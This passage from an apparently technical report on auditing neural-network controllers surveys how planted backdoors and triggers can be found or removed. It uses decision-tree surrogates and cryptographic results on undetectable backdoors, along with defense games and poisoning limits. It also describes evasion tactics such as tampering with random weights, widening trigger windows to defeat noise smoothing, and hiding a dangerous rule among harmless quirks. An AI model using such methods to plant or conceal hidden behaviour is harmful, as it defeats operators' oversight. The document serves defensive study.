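Before drawing any conclusion from an odd rule, an inspector should therefore replay it on the network, starting with the training examples in the suspicious leaf. CART gives a leaf the most common action among its examples, so a network that always chooses the same action in a given state will repeat the odd action in at least one of them. The inspector can then sample other states from the leaf to see how far the behavior extends. If the tree has made both of the pump's windows twice as wide as they really are, a quarter of the leaf lies in the true trigger region,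 and 20 states drawn uniformly from the leaf have only a 0.3% chance of all missing it.

Some artifacts pass this check. The VPN tree matched its network on every ordinary example, but when Jacobs and colleagues altered the three bytes the tree used, the network's performance did not change. If the network had followed the tree's rules, it would have misclassified every VPN connection. When they randomly altered more of the recording, the network's accuracy fell steadily, and it was no better than chance once they had changed the first 128 bytes. The network did rely on headers, as the tree suggested, but it did not need the three bytes in the tree's rules.

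Something similar could happen with two sensors whose readings normally rise and fall together. If the pump also measured its motor current, and current tracked pressure closely, the tree might define the trigger as a range of current while the network used pressure. Every recorded state would fit both versions. To tell them apart, the inspector has to change one reading at a time, even if the plant would not normally produce the resulting combination, and see which change makes the network switch actions.

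Checking a single decision may also not be enough. In the simplified Pong, the paddle missed the ball after a series of moves, so the inspector should also simulate the outcome, as when ranking disagreements. If the network does reproduce the rule, the behavior is real, but that doesn't prove anyone planted it. The Pong agents did follow the opponent's paddle, though nobody had intended them to.

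### How large a tree people can check

Ringer and Tokic say that controlled user studies would be needed to find out whether their pruned trees are easier to understand. Kohler and colleagues note that such studies are costly and cite an argument that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network.

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) is the most systematic study of tree size. In it, 69 people, both novices and experts in data analysis, answered 98 questions about trees, and the researchers recorded how long each answer took and whether it was correct. The trees were small, with 3 to 11 leaves. The depth of the deepest leaf a person had to consult to answer the question mattered most, more than the number of leaves, which researchers usually report.

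This makes triggers hard to find by eye, because narrow rules lie deep in a tree. The pump's trigger leaf comes after six questions, which is within the range of one to seven that Piltaver and colleagues tested. Each additional sensor with a narrow window adds two more questions, so a trigger with two extra sensors would come after ten. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites a limit of five to nine conditions for an explanation people can follow. Merging all the conditions on the same reading into one range shortens the rule, so the pump's six questions become three ranges and the ten questions become five.

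A fluent written summary should not replace the surrogate's rules, even if inspectors prefer it. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted an agent's actions from a tree, a program or one of two kinds of text. Those who had the tree answered about one more question correctly than those who had text. Yet people rated one of the text versions as more useful than the tree, and they found the program the hardest to use. An inspector's preference is therefore a poor guide to which format to use.

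These studies mostly measure whether people can follow a tree, which is easier than noticing that one of its rules should not be there. In their 2017 user study, Bastani and colleagues told participants that a model's structure might not reflect reality and asked them to ignore any such problems. That is a sensible way to test comprehension, but an auditor has to look for those problems. In 2026, Qian and colleagues asked people to work out a policy's action by hand and to rate how much they trusted the play in video clips, but neither task involves looking for a bad rule.

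Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners how well they could check that a Pong policy chose the right action for the right reasons. The practitioners rated INTERPRETER's program highest of the four methods compared. But these ratings are a small group of specialists' opinions about how easy the check would be, and they don't measure how many flaws the group would have caught. Nobody appears to have hidden a malicious rule in a tree and measured how often people find it. There is good evidence that people can work with trees of up to about ten leaves, but no evidence that they can spot sabotage even in trees that small.

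Software can extend that range by applying the tests before anyone reads the rules. In a tree that splits on one reading at a time, it can easily calculate each leaf's volume, count its narrow windows and compare its action with those of its neighbors. The drone trees of Farooq and Iqbal have about 1,800 leaves, which would take 30 hours to read at a minute each. Reading only the 50 most suspicious would take less than an hour. For an exact conversion, the software can find the lowest and highest values of each reading within a leaf by solving two linear programs per reading. The Rejoin controller has 6.4 million pieces, so at a millisecond per program this would take about 28 hours on one processor core.

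The inspector still has to make the physical judgment, and the ranking works only if trees fitted to networks without hidden triggers have few leaves that look like triggers. No published count of such leaves seems to exist. A large fitted tree probably has many small leaves with odd actions. A supplier who expected an inspection could add more by training harmless quirks into the network, which would make the one dangerous rule harder to pick out.

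## What theory says about finding a planted trigger

All the searches described so far can miss a trigger, and if some standard assumptions of cryptography hold, no method can be certain to find one in neural networks in general. The prospects are better if the auditor only has to judge a single suspicious state, or if the operator is willing to remove a backdoor without learning whether there was one.

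### A backdoor that no search can reach

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, build a backdoor from a digital signature scheme. In such a scheme, a secret key produces signatures for messages, and a public key lets anyone check a signature but not produce one. The attacker treats part of the network's input as a message and the rest, such as the last few digits of each reading, as a possible signature. A signature checker runs inside the network alongside the original controller. If the signature is invalid, as it almost always is, the controller's output passes through unchanged. Otherwise, the checker replaces it with whatever output the attacker wants.

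Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored network and the original differ, even if they have the weights. "Feasibly" means in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

A surrogate fitted from a feasible number of queries therefore cannot contain this backdoor. A fitting procedure can pick up a backdoor only by querying an input on which the backdoored network and the original differ, and a feasible procedure has almost no chance of hitting one here. Searching for inputs where the surrogate and the backdoored network disagree fails for the same reason. The search is also very unlikely to hit such an input, so the mismatches it finds are errors in the surrogate.

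An exact conversion would include the backdoor, but the tree would be too large to build. If the original and backdoored networks both had exact trees of manageable size, software could solve one linear program for each pair of overlapping leaves and find an input on which the networks differ. The theorem rules out such a search, so at least one of the trees must be too large.

The pump is too simple for this attack. If each of its three readings has 12 binary digits, there are about 69 billion possible states, and an auditor who made a million queries per second could try them all in 19 hours. A signature typically takes hundreds of binary digits, so it wouldn't fit in the pump's 36. It would fit in a camera image, or in the inputs to a controller with memory, because the attacker could spread it over many steps.

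Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide the signature checker, so someone who examined the weights might recognize it. They also describe a backdoor hidden in the weights themselves, for networks with one hidden layer of random weights where training sets only the output weights. The attacker follows the training procedure on unaltered data but tampers with the random number generator. The resulting weights have a periodic pattern along a secret direction, and adding a small fixed vector to any input reverses the network's decision. An efficient test that distinguished these weights from weights generated normally would also solve hard problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

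This first version uses cosine neurons, and a similar one for ReLU neurons relies on the planted clique conjecture, which holds that no feasible method can find a fully interconnected group of points hidden in a large random graph. Converting the ReLU version into a tree would not help, because converting a network and inspecting the resulting leaves is itself a test of the weights. If the tree were small enough to build, the auditor might see the leaf responsible for the sabotage, but no feasible inspection could reliably tell that tree from one made from a network with no planted trigger.

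Most controllers are not of this type, because their training adjusts every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the hidden pattern would survive such training. Unlike the signature version, this backdoor also reveals its key to anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it, because the trigger is the same shift for every input.

### Judging one suspicious state

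Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender doesn't have to find the trigger, only to recognize it. They define this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses how often each state occurs and picks a clean controller f from an agreed class.
2. A state x* is drawn at random from that distribution to serve as the trigger.
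3. The attacker picks a backdoored controller f* from the same class. It must act differently from f at x*, but the two may differ on at most a share ε of states.
4. The defender receives either f with a random state or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The defender sees the whole controller and can run it on further random states. A defender who guesses wins half the time. An operator who runs a surrogate alongside the network is in a similar position, because the plant supplies the state and the operator only has to judge it.

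The defender's chances depend on the trigger being random and on the attacker choosing f before seeing it. Consider controllers that run a pump in exactly one state. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose f to run the pump at x* and f* to run it at some other random state. Either way, the defender would receive a controller that runs the pump in one state, along with an unrelated random state, so no test could distinguish the two cases better than guessing.

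### Learning a copy and taking a vote

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and the *VC dimension* d of the class, which is the largest number of states to which the class can assign actions in every possible combination. Pump controllers with a single threshold on the level have a VC dimension of 1. They can run or stop the pump in any one state, but none runs it at a lower level and stops it at a higher one.

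The defender uses a form of distillation. They draw about 1/(5ε) random states, record the controller's action in each, and use these examples to predict its action in the suspicious state. They repeat this many times with new samples and take a majority vote of the predictions. If the winning prediction differs from the controller's actual action in the suspicious state, the defender reports a trigger.

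The samples are small on purpose. With 1/(5ε) states, each student has at most about a 20% chance of having seen any state where f and f* differ, so most students learn only the clean behavior. If m is the number of sampled states plus one, the best known prediction method errs with probability at most d/m. The vote as a whole then fails with probability at most 2d/m on a clean controller and about 4d/m on a backdoored one. These average 3d/m, and m is larger than 1/(5ε), so

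chance of winning ≥ 1 − 15dε

If the backdoor affects one state in a million, the defender's error is at most 0.0015% for a VC dimension of 1 and 1.5% for a VC dimension of 1,000. Above a VC dimension of about 33,000, the guarantee is no better than random guessing. Christiano and colleagues also prove that an attacker can limit any defender's success rate to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of states affected, so no method can do much better. The defense works only when ε is small compared with 1/d.

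A rarer trigger is harder to find by sampling but easier to recognize once it appears, because the students are less likely to have learned it. This supports comparing a surrogate with the network while the plant runs.

The best prediction method takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that a polynomial-time version of the vote works for any class that can be learned efficiently. If one-way functions exist, neural networks in general can't be. An auditor could use small trees as students instead, but the guarantee assumes that the trees can represent the controller's clean behavior. If they can't, their ordinary errors look like triggers.

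### Controllers that nobody can defend

For *circuits* of polynomial size, which can represent any program that runs in polynomial time, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. This result assumes that one-way functions exist and that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This kind of obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two programs with the same size and behavior the rewritten version came from.

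In the proof, the clean controller is a scrambled (obfuscated) program that uses a secret key to compute outputs that look random. The attacker "punctures" the key at the trigger, replacing it with one that works on every other input but reveals nothing about the correct output at the trigger. The attacker then writes the wrong output into the program for the trigger and obfuscates the result. If the attacker had written in the correct output, the program would behave exactly like the original, so obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. Because the punctured key reveals nothing about the correct output, the defender can't tell it from the wrong one.

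The proof shows that no efficient method can defend every network, since networks can imitate circuits. It does not show that a backdoor in a sensible controller is equally hard to detect, because it relies on a controller whose actions look random, and no engineer would run a pump with one. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender who had the original key could easily recognize the trigger. This is a reason to demand records of how a supplier built a controller, as well as the finished product.

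### Why the depth of a leaf can be enough

Small decision trees are much easier to defend. Suppose that the inputs are yes-or-no readings, all independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A leaf reached after k different questions then contains a share 2^(−k) of all inputs. The defender finds the leaf that the suspicious state reaches and reports a trigger if

2^(−k) ≤ δ/s

where s is the maximum number of leaves and δ is the acceptable chance of error. With 100 leaves and a 5% error, this means any leaf at a depth of 11 or more. The test needs no samples and takes about as long as running the tree once.

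To see why it works, suppose that the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k in the clean tree and one at depth k* in the backdoored tree. Together, the two leaves fix at most k + k* readings, so their overlap contains at least 2^(−k−k*) of all inputs. The trees disagree throughout the overlap, because each leaf gives only one action. The overlap therefore cannot be larger than ε:

2^(−k) × 2^(−k*) ≤ ε

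The clean tree has at most s leaves, so the leaves that each hold a share of δ/s or less together contain at most δ of all inputs. A random trigger will probably land in a larger leaf. If ε is below (δ/s)², then by the inequality the backdoored tree's leaf must be smaller than δ/s, and the test catches it. With 100 leaves and a 5% error, this requires the backdoor to affect fewer than one input in four million.

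This gives some theoretical support for treating tiny leaves as suspicious when reading a surrogate. If leaves are measured by volume instead of depth, the full pump tree's seven leaves and a 5% error give a cutoff of about 0.7% of the space. The test flags the trigger leaf and two harmless leaves beside it, which together cover 0.2%. However, the proof doesn't fully apply to thresholds on continuous readings, because moving the pump's threshold from 0.6 to 0.600001 changes the action in one state in a million without creating a small leaf.

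The argument also fails when readings depend on each other. Suppose a tank has two float switches at the same height, which disagree once in a million readings. The clean tree runs the pump when switch A is on, and the sabotaged tree runs it when switch B is on. Each tree tests only one switch, and both its leaves are common, yet an attacker who can falsify switch B controls the pump. Measuring how often the plant enters each leaf would not reveal this either. The proof requires the overlap between two common leaves to be common too, but here the leaves where the trees disagree overlap only once in a million readings.

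An attacker who chooses the trigger can delete a small leaf instead of creating one. Suppose the clean tree has an emergency stop for a very rare combination of readings, and the sabotaged tree leaves it out. In that emergency, the sabotaged tree sends the state to the large leaf that runs the pump, so the test does not detect the change. A random trigger would almost never land in the emergency leaf, but an attacker can aim for it. An inspector needs a list of the rules that ought to be there to detect that one is missing.

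The test also has to examine the tree that makes the decisions. If the auditor fitted the tree to a network and the tree missed the trigger, the triggered state lands in an ordinary leaf and passes. An exact conversion keeps the trigger, but the proof does not cover it because the tree's splits combine several readings. The number of leaves also makes the cutoff extremely strict. The lunar lander controller has 734 pieces, so even if the proof applied, a 5% error would require a trigger rarer than about one state in 215 million.

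A similar check for rarely used operations can fail completely on surrogates written as programs, because a readable program can contain a rule that rarely applies without having a branch that rarely runs. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula that differs from a clean one on a single input, yet on random inputs, each possible combination of values reaches each of its operations at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never true.

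### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not any are present. Its simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at some limit as a clock does, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. Each of the three questions looks random, so the chance that any of them goes wrong is at most about 45%. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user also almost never asks directly about a particular pair x and y whose answer an attacker has corrupted.

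The method extends to models whose correct outputs are close to a linear or polynomial formula. It queries random inputs that each look ordinary and combines the answers to work out what the output should be for the input of interest. When the correct behavior is close to a function from a family that includes shallow decision trees on yes-or-no inputs, the method can produce a complete clean model. In both cases it only needs to query the suspicious model, and it makes assumptions only about the correct behavior and the distribution of inputs. Unlike the game of Christiano and colleagues, it also lets the attacker choose which input to sabotage.

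This is the closest theoretical counterpart to replacing a network with a surrogate. It guarantees that the clean model will be essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor, so the clean model cannot reveal whether anybody tampered with the original. The guarantee does not cover a plant whose correct control is too complicated for these simple families.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) analyzed a less demanding protection, which adds random noise to the input several times and averages the outputs. Suppose the pump's operator varies each reading by up to 0.05 around the triggered state h = 0.95, q = 0.41 and p = 0.71. Only 4% of the altered states are still in the trigger region, so a majority vote runs the pump. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can widen both windows to 0.08, which puts 64% of the altered states in the trigger region and defeats the protection.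 But the trigger region is then 16 times larger, so uniform sampling needs only about 4,700 states to find it instead of 75,000.

### Which assumptions the theorems need

The negative results all depend on unproved assumptions about what computers cannot do efficiently:

| Result | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Signature backdoor that no query can find | One-way functions exist |
| Backdoor hidden in random cosine neurons | Certain problems on arbitrary lattices are hard |
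| Backdoor hidden in random ReLU neurons | Planted clique is hard |
| Circuits that nobody can defend efficiently | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Voting, leaf depth and removal without detection | None of this kind |

In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a faster quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm exploits algebraic properties that generic lattices lack, and that it has an advantage only at extremely large sizes. The backdoor in cosine neurons relies on arbitrary lattices, so the algorithm does not undermine it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, reports no improved attack on lattices without this structure. The panel adds that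 other findings in Anthropic's work strengthen the theory behind cryptography based on such lattices. The assumption behind the cosine backdoor is therefore, if anything, a little safer than before.

The algorithm also does not directly affect planted clique or one-way functions in general, and CIRG does not discuss obfuscation. The theorems also still hold after OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, because none of them assumes the hypothesis. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that the refutation does not prove that P equals NP, which would have ruled out one-way functions.

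### Backdoors that come from training

An attacker has to construct these cryptographic backdoors deliberately, and there is good reason to think poisoned training data cannot produce them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples installs the backdoor, the model has learned to tell triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and learn the same distinction. The attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to plant a trigger rule that is too hard for anyone to learn.

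Kaneko tested this on four language models using triggers that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together as the number of examples increased. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

Labeled examples of the trigger are hard for an auditor to get. Anyone who has them already knows that the backdoor exists, so the result is mainly useful for mapping a trigger region after an incident. Kaneko's proof does not cover simulators, but a tampered simulator like that of Rathbun and colleagues probably has the same limitation as poisoned labels, because it can shape the network only through the experience it provides.

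The cryptographic theorems are therefore most relevant when a supplier delivers finished weights. They rule out any feasible audit that is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every network. They do not show that ordinary backdoors are undetectable, and 75,000 uniform queries can find a trigger like the pump's. An operator who trains the network in-house avoids the risk of hand-built weights, but has to control the random numbers as well as the data and code, because tampering with those numbers is enough to plant the backdoor in cosine neurons.
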